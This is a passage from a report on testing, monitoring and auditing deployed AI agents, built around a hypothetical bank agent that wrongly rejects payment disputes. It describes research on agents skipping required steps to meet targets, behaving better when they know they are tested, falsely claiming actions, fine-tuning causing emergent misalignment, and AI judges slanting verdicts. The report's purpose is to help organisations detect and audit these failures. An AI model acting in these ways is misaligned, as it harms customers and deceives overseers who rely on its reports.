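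Fine-tuning is a riskier change because it alters the model itself. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. GPT-4o is an old model, and it is unclear whether ordinary business records could have this effect. But a bank that fine-tunes an agent on old disputes, some of which its staff rejected unfairly, can no longer rely on the provider's tests of the original model.

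Changes to the system can also make it safer. Ma and colleagues repaired their simulated workflows without changing the models. One repair sent the requester's permissions with each question, so that the specialist agent could disclose only what the requester was entitled to see. Another required a separate check of the evidence before anyone could record the cause of an incident. In 100 new runs, 20 for each kind of work, the original failure occurred three times.

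The repair results are encouraging, but the retest used only one model, so its three failures in 100 can't be compared directly with the rates for all ten. With 20 runs of each kind, a repaired workflow that never failed could still have a failure rate above 10%. The researchers' auditing agent also reported 30 other findings in the repaired systems. Even so, the experiment supports engineers' likely expectation that a rule holds better in software than in instructions. Salesforce's CRMArena-Pro, a 2025 benchmark of sales and service work, also shows the weakness of instructions. Agents built on the models of the time did almost nothing to protect confidentiality until researchers added a prompt about it, and the prompt often made them worse at their ordinary tasks.

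### How well people and models catch errors

Many firms rely on a person to catch the agent's mistakes. Some of the clearest experimental evidence on how well people do this comes from radiology and predates agents. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

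Reviewers of payment disputes face a different task from the radiologists and may do better or worse. The radiologists had the image in front of them, whereas a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has less to work with. A bank would be prudent to assume that its staff will miss a good share of plausible errors until it has planted some and measured how many they miss. The study also suggests that having reviewers form a view before they see the agent's recommendation would be an easy improvement.

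Because people are slow, firms also use AI models to check agents. Li, Fung and colleagues later had each model judge its own runs, and the models labelled 247 of their 298 violations (83%) as unethical. A model that breaks a rule to meet a target may therefore be able to spot the breach when it has no target. The figure doesn't account for false alarms, so a checker that flagged every case would score 100%.

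Ma and colleagues' auditing agent caught all 44 planted failures in a set of 100 runs, but it also filed findings on 33 of the 56 runs without a planted failure. Some of those findings may have been real problems that nobody had planted. When the researchers required the auditor to cite the exact steps behind each finding, a reader could trace 80 of its 81 findings to the record. When they simply asked for comments, the same model produced 87 findings, of which only 42 were traceable. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since Grok 4.20 caught only 18 of the 44 planted failures under the citation requirement.

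AI judges can also slant their verdicts. Lynch and colleagues showed judges 18 records in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that AI had complied. The right answer was always no. When the prompt said that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it was wrong in 3.3%. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of cases under the first prompt. This doesn't prove that other models are neutral, because the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

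A stricter definition of compliance cut the errors sharply. An option to decline also helped, although some Claude models given that option still answered wrongly in up to 27% of cases. A dispute over a sofa probably doesn't involve such strong commitments, but a bank can still avoid much of the problem by asking the checking model a precise question, such as whether the agent wrote to the shop before rejecting the claim, and not telling it how the answer will be used.

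### What a deploying firm could copy

An auditor can rerun one rejected claim without the 95% target to find out what caused a shortcut, and the bank could make this comparison a routine test. It could run 50 old disputes in which the shop had not replied, each five times with the target and five times without it. Ordinary software could then search the 500 logs for a message to the shop. If the agent skipped the message in 30% of runs with the target and 5% without it, the bank would know that the target was causing harm, without reinvestigating any disputes.

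*CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation of competing coffee businesses, offers a sensible way to choose the target. Its designers first told agents only to maximize profit, measured what they achieved, and saw no misconduct. They then set targets above anything the agents had reached. If the disputes agent honestly closes 88% of cases in a day, a target of 85% would put no pressure on it. The bank should test 95%, and perhaps 99% in case managers set more ambitious targets.

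The bank could also use peralice's extra line and tell the agent in half of the runs that it is taking part in a test. If the agent writes to more shops in those runs, the bank's clean results may make the agent look better than it is. In other versions, the bank could remove a tool, make it unreliable or switch to a cheaper model, changing only one thing at a time.

Testing would take little time compared with the 10,000 hours needed to reinvestigate 30,000 disputes. Li, Fung and colleagues used about 80 runs per model, and Zhang and colleagues used 875 runs in their main test. A human expert scored 105 of those 875 runs to check the AI judge. The two sets of scores agreed well, though the judge sometimes classified neutral phrases as malicious. At 20 minutes each, scoring 105 runs would take a bank employee 35 hours. Both teams have published their code, as have Ma and colleagues, so the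 bank's engineers could build on existing work.

Charges for running the models vary too much for a general estimate, but they can limit how much a firm tests. peralice tested only one added line because of the expense. For most firms, the larger cost is probably the test copy of the system, with imitation tools that behave like the real ones but cannot reach customers. Smaller firms that buy a finished agent could ask the vendor to run the comparison and show them the logs.

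If the bank reuses the 50 disputes after each change to the system, it should keep them from anyone who fine-tunes the agent. Otherwise a good score may be as uninformative as Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score on blackmail tests.

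## Studies of agents in use

Experiments can show that a target makes an agent cut corners in an invented company. To learn how often this happens in real companies, researchers need access to the agents those companies use, and few firms give it. Most studies so far rely on what developers, testers or model providers chose to report.

### What developers report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed accounts. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the interviews and the 86 surveyed systems that had reached production or a pilot. Among systems whose field was known, 44% served finance or banking. Some of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

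Developers of 60 systems reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. In 68% of the systems it takes at most ten, and in 47% fewer than five. If each step is 99% accurate, an agent has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error and an 82% chance of completing 20. Frequent stops therefore limit how many errors build up before somebody could notice. The hypothetical bank's disputes agent, which takes 20 steps and settles most cases alone, would be in the minority that take more than ten.

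The developers supplied these figures, and nobody checked them against logs. It is also unclear how much a person does when stepping in. They might read the whole file or just click a button.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had given their agent a fixed workflow. An insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A disputes agent whose fixed workflow includes writing to the shop could not skip that step, but it could still write a useless message. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world* reports that an IBM speaker at a Singapore event said most of the company's clients in the region were limiting autonomy for now.

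Only 31 developers told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate their agents. People check the output in 74% of those systems, another AI model judges it in 52%, and software checks it against fixed rules in 42%. Many teams use more than one method. With so few answers, the true share of systems that people check could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%, even if the 31 were a random sample.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give some users one version of the agent and the rest another. If the bank's managers compared two versions of the disputes agent by the share of cases closed within a day, a version that skipped investigations would score higher. User feedback wouldn't help much either, because a customer with a rejected claim does not know what the agent failed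 to do.

Two teams had a better arrangement, in which an AI judge scored its confidence in each answer and experts received the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample matters in the sofa case because a judge might well give a high score to a neatly worded rejection.

Six teams gave their agents read-only access to data. Another gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. This may be an ordinary fault in the permissions, or the agent may have been working around a restriction to finish its task. Pan and colleagues do not say which.

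### Singapore's pilot with outside testers

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired firms that deploy AI applications with companies that test them. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that 17 deploying firms and 16 testers took part. Participants included Standard Chartered, the Singapore bank UOB and a public hospital. The tester had to be a different organization from the builder and test the finished application, not just the underlying model.

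Fifteen of the 17 applications summarized documents, and three used a model to direct an agent. Most were therefore simpler than the disputes agent, and 12 had a person in the loop.

Each deploying firm chose the risks that mattered most to it. At least 15 firms prioritised inaccurate or incomplete output. Breaking rules specific to the firm's work and producing unsafe content were each a concern for at least nine. Bias, reputation, security and data leaks ranked lower. Misaligned behaviour was not a category, although a tester checking whether the disputes agent complied with card payment law might have asked whether it investigated claims before rejecting them.

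Testers had little time. Many of the tests took the two firms 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks, and most testers ran a few hundred cases. Even if an agent made no errors in 300 cases, its failure rate could still be about 1%, or 100 wrong decisions a day at the hypothetical bank.

To have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI gives in a guest article in the foundation's report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is only 63%.

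The foundation counted the difficulties that testers met:

| Difficulty | Applications affected | How it might arise with the disputes agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or generating suitable test data | 13 | Nobody has reinvestigated the old disputes, so the right answers are unknown |
| Slow or limited access to the application | 5 | The test copy can handle only a few cases at a time |
| Confidentiality, privacy and security | 5 | The bank will not let customers' files leave its network |
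| No detailed record of intermediate steps | 4 | The tester sees the rejection but not whether the agent wrote to the shop |
| Access to human experts | 4 | Experienced disputes staff are busy with live cases |
| Results that differ between runs | 3 | The agent investigates a claim on Monday and rejects the same claim unread on Tuesday |

The missing records affected only four applications, but they would be the worst of these problems for anyone looking for skipped investigations. Changi General Hospital's application, which summarizes medical reports and recommends when the patient should come back, is an example of how testers can use such records. The testing company SoftServe compared the final text with an expert's answer. It also separately checked the facts the model had extracted and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guidelines. The hospital could then tell whether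 a wrong recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline.

In its case study of the hospital, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) suggests having the application cite the source text for each fact, which makes a reviewer's work easier. It also mentions that it is hard to get busy experts to test each small improvement.

The organizers did not ask to see the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit banks. As a result, the public can learn how 17 firms tested their applications but not how many applications did badly.

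The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a permanent programme, replaced the pilot in July 2025. Tests last up to three months and lead to a published case study but not regulatory approval, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the total had reached 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The latest 13 included a hiring agent and an accounting product with autonomous agents. Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testers. Pilot participants had asked for such a scheme and for standards that would ensure two testers of the same system reached the same result, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* page.

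In one of the newer case studies, a medical school had an outside company test a voice assistant that students use to practise talking to patients. The AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that fixing one problem occasionally caused another elsewhere. A bank that changed its disputes agent's instructions to stop it taking a shortcut would have the same reason to rerun all its other tests.

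### Case studies and live tests in finance

Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, runs a project called MindForge with 24 banks, insurers and other firms. In March 2026, while its guidelines on AI risk were still a proposal, MAS published two handbooks on managing that risk and a set of case studies. The 23 pages of case studies cover DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*).

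DBS, a large Singapore bank, tracks all its AI models in one central repository and assesses how much depends on each use. It gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant it built in-house and released in phases, with human oversight and strict data controls. An examiner could use such a repository to find out that a disputes agent exists. A phased release would limit the harm from an early fault, provided someone checked the rejected claims before the next phase. Yeo's account describes these controls but gives no error rates, so a reader cannot judge how well they work.

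Singapore's banking association published its own handbook that month. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026), the handbook drew on more than 30 uses of generative AI at member banks, and its two worked examples are summarizing documents and writing code. Neither example resembles an agent that decides whether customers get their money back.

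Britain's AI Live Testing programme could produce more direct evidence, because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) works with firms while they test AI in real markets. The first group began in late 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). The second group started testing in April 2026 and includes Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme* (2026). The uses being tested in the second group include credit scoring insights, money laundering checks and payments made by agents.

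The FCA (2026) plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation would be most useful if it reported how many cases were tested, how many went wrong, and any behaviour that surprised the firm. A list of lessons learned would be much less useful to a bank deciding whether to let an agent reject claims.

### Hospitals, clinics and design offices

Medicine has a stronger tradition of measuring errors. Doctors at Singapore General Hospital built Peach, an assistant that suggests how to prepare a patient for surgery. Peach replies in text and takes no actions, so it is not an agent. The hospital reports that the team spent about a month in late 2024 adding its guidelines to a government-built AI assistant.

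In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, Ke and colleagues evaluate the chatbot they built. They ran it silently on 80 real cases, three times each, and its first answer was correct in 78. That is a good result for software built so quickly, but with only 80 cases the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. Repeating each case shows whether the answers are stable but adds little information about other patients.

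The clinic chain Penda Health built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a red warning if it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits in Nairobi by clinicians with and without the assistant. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant.

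Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and both had an interest in a good result. Outside physicians counted the errors, which makes the finding more credible. At first, about 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Among clinicians with the assistant, the rate fell to about 20% only after Penda began coaching them and tracking how they responded. The assistant's effect depended heavily on how staff used it, which a test of GPT-4o alone could not have predicted.

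Other hospital studies mainly measure time. In a 2025 trial in *NEJM AI*, Lukac and colleagues studied 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each physician received one of two commercial tools that draft notes from a conversation with a patient, or neither tool. One product reduced the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. Physicians reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically. A hospital choosing between the products would need to know how many of those errors reached the signed note.

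Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, has tested AI products in hospitals alongside doctors, using anonymised patient data and without anyone using the output to make decisions about patients. This is safer for patients and can reveal a great deal about accuracy, but it cannot show whether busy doctors would notice a blood test missing from discharge papers.

Neither of the two larger collections of cases covers building design. The 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed include several in software engineering and one in materials safety. The titles in the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) include a manufacturer's internal knowledge bot and a property developer's chatbot for managers, but nothing resembling an agent that chooses steel beams. Results from software engineering may not carry over to building design, because a programmer can run code within minutes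 to see whether it works, while a beam sized for the wrong load may stand for years before the room above it holds enough weight to reveal the error.

### What model providers can see in their usage records

A provider can study thousands of customers without interviewing each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface. A tool call is a request by the model to use a tool, for example to look up an account. The researchers had Claude classify each call because privacy rules prevented them from reading the records.

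Claude classified 73% of the calls as involving a person in some way and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share of calls involving a person was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones.

The 73% figure could be too high, because the researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

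The low share of irreversible actions is also less reassuring than it seems, because a wrongly rejected insurance claim would probably count as reversible even if the customer never complained.

Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its own coding agent, whose sessions it can follow from start to finish. New users let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

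That interpretation is reasonable for programmers, who can see the changes to the code and test them. It is much weaker for payment disputes, where a supervisor watching the agent would see only that cases were closing on time. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work may take significant effort in law, medicine or finance. It also sells agents and would benefit if regulators required fewer approvals.

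Software engineering made up almost half of the tool calls in the sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sample includes no customers of other model providers. It may well also omit banks that reach Claude through another company's cloud service or have an agreement that Anthropic will keep no data. Anthropic dropped any group of similar actions that came from too few customers, so an unusual agent at a single bank would not appear. Some of the riskiest activity, including attempts to steal passwords, probably came from customers running security tests.

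A later study by Anthropic (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people. All of them used Claude Code, a coding agent, so the study cannot fill the gap in evidence about agents that handle insurance claims or medical records.

### How many looked for misaligned behaviour

| Study | Evidence | What the researchers or testers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Interviews with 20 teams, survey answers on 86 systems | How developers build, restrict and check agents |
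| AI Verify Foundation | Tests of 17 applications | Mainly accuracy, compliance and safety of content |
| Ke and colleagues | 80 surgical cases, three answers each | Accuracy and potential harm |
| Korom and colleagues | 39,849 clinic visits | Clinical errors |
| Lukac and colleagues | 238 physicians | Mainly time spent on notes |
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls, plus coding sessions | Autonomy, human involvement and risk |

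Three of these six studies looked mainly at accuracy or safety and one at productivity. The other two examined how much freedom agents have and how people supervise them. None of the six was designed to measure misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic probably came closest to having the data needed to check whether agents did the work their instructions called for, because Claude had access to each tool call, the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. But the researchers studied risk and autonomy instead. They also could not reliably link separate requests into one session, so some skipped steps would have been impossible to find.

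Testers have begun to describe failures of this kind. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* lists processing the wrong refund, falsely claiming to have taken an action, and exceeding permitted boundaries. In the disputes system, software could detect a false claim fairly easily by comparing every letter that mentions an inquiry to the shop with the log of messages sent.

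A bank could also learn from its own records. Suppose it introduced the 95% target on 1 June. A researcher could take the disputes from May and July in which the shop had not replied, and compare how often the agent rejected the claim without writing to the shop. If the share rose from 4% to 30% and the bank had changed nothing else, the target would be the likely cause. Because the study would use real disputes that the agent had already handled, the agent could not have recognized it as a test.

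### Which firms let researchers in

Firms that volunteer for such studies may be better run than the rest. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks that use AI agents to handle disputes, 20 are careful and have an error rate of 1%, and the other 80 have a rate of 5%. If half of the careful banks and one in twenty of the others admit researchers, the study will cover 14 banks and find an average error rate of 2.1%, while the true average is 4.2%. Recruiting more banks in the same way would reduce the random error in the estimate but not the bias toward careful banks.

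Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network, and some companies could not take part because of their own policies. The main results exclude agents that had not reached a pilot. They recommend treating their findings as evidence of how leading teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. That seems right, and it makes the lack of benchmarks at 15 of the 20 teams more worrying, because less capable firms probably test even less.

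A further problem with case studies that firms write about themselves is that the firm chooses the measure of success. Klarna, a Swedish bank known for pay-later shopping, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, including refunds and disputes. It said the assistant did the work of 700 people and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again.

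The first announcement may have been accurate, but repeat inquiries fall when customers give up as well as when an assistant solves their problems. The customer with the missing sofa would have counted as a success if she had read her letter and never written back.

Regulators can partly overcome this reluctance because they can describe a failure without naming the firm. The FCA said it would publish a report later in 2026 on good and poor practice in AI, separate from its evaluation of the live tests. The examples of poor practice would be especially valuable, since banks have little reason to publish their own.

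## Internal audits, outside assurance and insurance

A bank's internal auditors can ask for almost any record of its disputes agent, while outside researchers need the bank's permission to study it. The auditors took no part in building the agent, and they can examine it even if no customer has complained.

### An audit of the disputes agent

The auditors first set a scope, for example the agent's work from July to September, along with its instructions, its permissions and the approvals staff gave. A narrower scope, such as "controls over refunds", would sound reasonable but leave out every rejected claim.

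They also need an inventory of the bank's agents, and should check the one they are given. They can compare it with the model provider's invoices and the list of accounts able to call the model. An account that nobody can explain may belong to an unregistered agent. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products, advises giving third-party systems as much attention as internal ones, so the inventory should also include the vendor's fraud-scoring agent.

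The auditors next check the logs. The agent handled 920,000 disputes in those 92 days. If it mishandled five a day, as in the earlier example, there are 460 bad cases, all among the 36,800 claims it rejected for insufficient evidence with no reply from the shop on file. The auditors can check all 36,800 instead of a sample. Auditors commonly test up to about 60 items for a control that operates many times a day, but a random 60 from all the disputes would have a 3% chance of including a bad case, and 60 from the 36,800 would have a 53% chance. Once the auditors have matched the logs against the bank's payments and letters to make sure nothing is missing, software can search each of the 36,800 claims for a message to the shop. The auditors can then read some of the messages, in case the agent has been sending useless ones.

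*Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) mentions three controls that firms with agents are likely to have: human approval before high-impact actions, activity logs, and access rights tied to a role. To test the access rights, an auditor reads the settings and then uses the agent's account in a test copy to try actions the agent should not be able to take, such as opening the file of a customer who has no dispute. The auditor could also search for refunds split to avoid approval, such as two refunds of £600 on one £1,200 claim when the approval threshold is £1,000.

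To test human approval, the auditors might take 60 refunds above £1,000 and check that an authorized person approved each one before it was paid. They should also check the approval times, because a reviewer who approved 50 refunds in ten minutes did not read the files.

A written finding usually gives the facts, the rule broken, the cause, the consequence and what managers have agreed to do. In this case, the agent rejected 460 claims worth about £276,000 without contacting the shop, although the bank's policy requires an investigation. The probable cause is the 95% target, and the head of disputes agrees to reopen the claims and change the target by 31 January. In February the auditors run the same search on new logs to check whether the problem is fixed, rather than relying on the disputes team's assurance.

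Little of this is new to auditors. ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, has long had standards for planning, performing and reporting such work, and has now updated them for the first time since 2020, according to Bramwell's *ISACA Revamps IT Audit Framework*.

### Process, compliance and behaviour

An auditor can check whether a process exists, whether people followed it, or whether the system behaves acceptably. The bank's policy requires staff to approve large refunds, so a process exists, and if all 60 approvals are in order, staff followed it. An audit report that covered only the policy and the approvals would then be accurate and entirely favourable, even though the agent behaved unacceptably by rejecting 460 claims without investigating them.

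The opinion article in American Banker draws part of this distinction. It says a ban on unsanctioned tools is only an instruction, while governance requires auditable evidence that staff obey the ban and a defined consequence when they don't. That is good advice, but it doesn't address whether the agent itself behaves acceptably.

Behaviour is harder to audit partly because the auditor needs a standard to measure it against. A specific rule such as "write to the shop before rejecting a claim" is easier to test than "treat customers fairly". If managers never wrote down what the agent must do before it rejects a claim, the auditors have to work out a standard from consumer law or the bank's promises to customers, and the disputes team may well contest it.

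### What internal auditors have examined

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main international body, updated its AI Auditing Framework in 2024. The IIA (2024) says auditors can use it to assess a firm's AI strategy and governance, identify risks, and evaluate controls over data, algorithms and cybersecurity. The framework comes with a checklist, which the IIA calls a quick-start guide, and aims for "reasonable assurance", which in auditing means a high but not absolute level of confidence. The institute has since added questionnaires for managers, risk staff, audit committees and boards, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026). These are sensible places to start, but a questionnaire about the disputes agent would probably collect the same truthful but unhelpful answers as the compliance officer's survey.

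Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of audit departments say they include AI assessments in their audit plans. But an assessment could be just a review of the firm's AI policy, and some of the planned audits may not have been done. In *Focus on the Future 2026*, a survey of 213 audit leaders, fewer than 30% felt confident auditing AI risks. The software vendor Optro commissioned the survey and benefits if auditors feel they need help, but auditors have little reason to understate their own skills.

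The Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27* surveyed 797 heads of audit and senior auditors in Britain and the rest of Europe. They ranked digital disruption, a category that includes AI, second of 16 risks for importance but last for the maturity of their organizations' risk management. It came 12th for the adequacy of audit coverage and 15th for confidence that coverage was in proportion to the risk. It also ranked first for increasing coverage, so the gap may narrow. The Internal Audit Foundation's global version, *Risk in Focus Identifies the World's 5 Highest Risks*, drew more than 3,000 responses and similarly found some of the weakest governance and lowest audit coverage among the fastest-changing risks.

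The headline results of these surveys don't include the number of departments that have audited an AI agent or searched its logs. Digital disruption is a broad category that could include a bank's audit of its move to a new cloud service.

Funding is another constraint. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), 30% of audit heads called their funding insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier. Budget cuts were more common in health care, where they affected a third of audit departments, than in financial services, where 9% of departments had cuts and 40% had increases. The hospital with the discharge agent may therefore have nobody who can audit that agent.

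### Independence, access and published audits

Most of the audit heads in the Internal Audit Foundation's North American survey report to the board or its audit committee on the substance of their work, which helps protect them from managers who dislike a finding. But most also run at least one other function, and risk management is among the most common. An audit head who also runs risk management would be checking her own staff's approval of the disputes agent.

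Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays, but it is still a good reason to be wary when a company picks its own assessor.

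Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its replies will miss problems they could find by looking inside it. The bank's auditors have excellent access to the instructions, tools and logs, but they can only query the licensed model. This limit hardly matters for the 460 rejected claims, because the logs are enough to review them.

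Private firms seldom publish internal audits, so most public examples come from government. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked their crime prediction system for bias. In January 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's hospitals had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from the generative AI chat tools that staff used in patient care. Neither audit concerned an agent, and the hospital audit dealt mainly with whether a process for managing risks existed. But both named the organization at fault, which bank supervisors rarely do.

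Requiring private firms to publish audits has not worked well so far. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and post a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

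### What certificates cover

Companies can also hire outsiders to certify them. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to manage its AI. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. AIUC-1 is a newer scheme specifically for agents.

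| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2, Type 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a process exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did people follow it? | Partly, from samples | Yes, for the controls in scope | Partly, in the yearly audit |
| Does the agent behave acceptably? | Not directly | Rarely | Partly, mainly under attack |
| Who pays the assessor? | The company seeking the certificate | The company seeking the report | The company seeking the certificate |
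| How often do checks recur? | Yearly, with a full reassessment every three years | Usually yearly | Controls yearly, technical tests at least quarterly |
| What do outsiders see? | Usually the certificate and its scope | Usually nothing, though customers can ask for the report in confidence | The certificate; buyers have to ask for the latest test results |

The bank could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its agent kept rejecting claims, as long as the bank had assessed the risks and reviewed its procedures. A SOC 2 report might be more relevant to the agent's decisions if it included the optional "processing integrity" category, which covers whether processing is complete, valid and accurate. Many SOC 2 reports omit that category and focus on security.

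AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, is the only one of the three that requires tests of the agent itself. It has 51 requirements, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for help with certification. Audit firms review a company's policies and controls, the service advertised in BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, while AIUC carries out the technical tests. In a podcast episode, *AIUC-1*, an AIUC co-founder and a representative of Schellman, its first accredited auditor, promote the scheme by saying that an agent has to pass thousands of simulated attacks. This is a commercial claim. Nobody attacked the disputes agent, and even if the claim is accurate, simulated attacks could easily miss a shortcut that an agent takes to meet its target, as could the tests that the FSB suggested.

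Sensiba, another audit firm that sells the service, says the first step is to define the agent and its architecture. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which agent, tools and data to include. The company can also meet some of the requirements on safety and social harm with documents alone. Zeltser recommends that buyers check which model versions the audit covered and ask for the latest quarterly results.

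AIUC also has an unusual conflict of interest because it writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That reply is weaker if AIUC bears little of each loss itself, and the podcast describes the insurance as tied to the Lloyd's of London market, where other underwriters commonly take on much of the risk.

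Companies mostly get certificates because buyers ask for them. The vendor of the fraud-scoring agent has a good reason to get one, since banks will want to see it. The bank doesn't sell its own disputes agent, so nobody is likely to ask it for a certificate. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, lists JP Morgan as a fellow member, but a bank can join to influence what its vendors must do without certifying anything of its own.

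### How an insurer could demand tests

An insurer, by contrast, might have a reason to ask about the in-house agent, because an underwriter decides whether to accept a risk, on what terms and at what price, before selling a policy. For the disputes agent, the underwriter could ask for the log search, the results of tests with and without the 95% target, and notice of any change of model. The policy could exclude losses from rejected claims until a person reviews those claims.

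Suppose the underwriter puts the chance of a £5 million loss at 2% a year. The expected loss is £100,000 a year, and with expenses and profit the annual premium might be £150,000. If good test results persuaded the underwriter that the chance was 1%, the premium could fall to £75,000. The bank could then spend up to £75,000 a year on testing without losing money, even if the tests had no other benefit.

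This has worked for other technologies. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, because an explosion would cost it far more than an inspection. Insurers that sold cover against hacking began to insist on basic precautions, such as a second login step, only after heavy losses from ransomware around 2020.

The incentive is also much weaker in the sofa case, because an insurer loses money only when somebody makes a claim. The customer who believed her letter and gave up costs it nothing, so the insurer has much more reason to test whether the agent pays out too much than whether it pays out too little.

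### The new exclusions

So far, many insurers seem more interested in avoiding AI risks than in testing for them. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that American insurers can adopt. (It is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001.) In January 2026 the office introduced three optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage, and wrongs such as libel.

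The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for products and completed work, removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The office's narrower form uses the same phrase but excludes only "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The third form excludes all three kinds of harm.

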